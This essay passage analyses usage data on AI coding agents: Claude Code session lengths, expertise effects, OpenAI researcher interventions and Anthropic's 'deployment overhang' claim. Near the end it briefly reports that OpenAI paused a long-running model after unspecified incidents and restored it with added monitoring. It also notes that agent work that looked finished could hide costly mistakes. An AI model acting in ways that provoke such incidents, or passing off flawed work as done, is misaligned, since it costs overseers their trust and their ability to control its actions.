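Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. If one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and these turns were spread evenly across sessions, about one session in 250 would include one.

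Each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per turn, twice as many as when the user kept control of the details. Sixteen actions would take less than eight minutes at the pace of Zhu's sessions, if each needed one pass.

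Claude also did more per prompt for people who seemed to know the subject. A prompt from a novice led to about 5 actions, and one from an expert to about 12. Most of this gap probably comes from differences in the work. When Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up its five-point scale of expertise came with about 9% more actions. That compounds to 41% over four steps, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

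This study does measure success, counting a session as a "verified success" if Claude judged that the person had got what they wanted and there was hard evidence for it, such as passing tests or committed code. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for intermediate or more expert users. On the looser standard of at least partial success, the rates were 77% for novices and 91–92% for the others. The gap between the two standards suggests that many sessions went reasonably well without leaving hard evidence.

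The link between expertise and success is less certain than it appears from these numbers, because Claude inferred each user's expertise from the same transcript it used to judge the outcome, partly from who corrected whom. A competent person could look like a novice in a session that goes badly. Anthropic compared similar tasks, but that doesn't remove this problem.

Both of Anthropic's studies leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. This is their biggest gap for judging launch claims. A script can restart an agent all night with nobody at the keyboard, so the runs most like those in the announcements may be missing from the data. The studies also cover only one company's product, whose users mostly write software, and people may use other agents differently.

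### How often OpenAI's researchers step in

In its September 2026 report on research acceleration, OpenAI grouped the tasks its researchers had given to coding agents by how long a person would have needed to do them. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

Those hours measure human time, so they don't show how long the agents ran. OpenAI also doesn't explain what counts as an intervention, so one could be anything from a one-word answer to an hour of debugging. An AI classifier judged whether the tasks succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

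Naam found in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the agents succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. For the first seven months of 2026, he estimated that their success rate was 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the other months.

Naam argues that an AI could do research on its own only if it could reliably complete many such tasks in sequence, over work that takes people weeks or months. If a four-hour job had 16 independent parts, each with an 86% chance of success, an agent would complete the whole job unaided only 9% of the time. OpenAI's later estimates for tasks of four to eight hours were higher, reaching about a third in October, so the assumption of independent parts doesn't quite fit real jobs. Still, few managers would leave a person unsupervised on work they completed only a third of the time.

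Naam's measure probably understates what the agents could do. When a researcher steps in, the task no longer counts as completed unaided, even if the agent would have succeeded without help. A researcher might interrupt because she has a better idea or wants the answer sooner. But OpenAI says that agents still need significant steering to succeed, especially on complex tasks, so many of the interventions must have been necessary.

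Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise in its success rates between March and October may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. If researchers had learned not to delegate tasks the agents would fail, the success rate would have risen even with no change in the model.

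TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader types of work between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The agents had a high success rate at monitoring training runs, but an agent can easily run all night on that work while doing very little. TechRadar also reports that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct, so an uninterrupted run may only postpone the human work.

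OpenAI's total use of agents grew much faster than the agents' success rates. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Infobae reports that by October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

That is about 46 agent-hours a day, and two-thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at their busiest. Even a researcher who did nothing but watch agents for eight hours could have given each agent-hour only about ten minutes of attention.

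### Could agents handle more than people let them do?

Anthropic thinks models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Part of its case is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, which suggests that users were slowly catching up with what existing models could do.

Anthropic also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code. From August to December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures are encouraging because they include a measure of success. But Anthropic released new models during those months, and a better model would raise success and reduce interventions even if people had always given it as much freedom as it could handle. Anthropic also doesn't give the success rates, and a rise from 10% to 20% would have very different implications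 from a rise from 40% to 80%.

Anthropic contrasts METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the 99.9th percentile run in Claude Code, which lasts about 42 minutes. It says the two figures aren't directly comparable, but takes them together as a sign that people give models less freedom than the models could handle.

The comparison adds very little to the argument. If the agent works seven times as fast as a person, it can do almost five hours of human work in 42 minutes, and the gap disappears. Someone who needs the code to work may also sensibly choose shorter turns. By Ord's constant-risk rule, a user who wanted 90% reliability from the same model instead of 50% would give it tasks that take a person about 44 minutes, which it would finish in about six minutes at that speed.

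Most people also don't have a five-hour job to hand over every time they open the program. Renaming a button doesn't need a longer run, so the 45-second median is weak evidence of unused capability.

There is probably still some overhang, because people need time to discover what a new model can do, and many of Claude's questions concern things its users could have settled beforehand. But OpenAI's figures suggest that the overhang is smaller than a comparison with METR's horizons would imply, because researchers who knew these models unusually well still stepped in on most of the long tasks that succeeded. A company could measure the overhang by randomly giving some users' agents more freedom on similar tasks, then comparing the finished work and the time people spent correcting it.

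People may also limit an agent because of what it might do, even when it could keep running. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents, then restored it with added monitoring.

Some practitioners let their agents run much longer than the usage data suggest is normal. Alberti's eight-hour overnight run at Cognition is one example. Amp, which makes a coding agent, has described two-hour tasks that come back with proof of work. Two hours with proof may be more useful to a customer than eight without it, because someone has to check the result. These are anecdotes from companies that sell agents, and people rarely publicise runs that produce nothing useful.

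After almost 24 hours, one GPT-5.5 user's agent estimated that its task was 65 to 70% done. If that estimate was right and the pace held steady, the agent would have needed another 10 to 13 hours.
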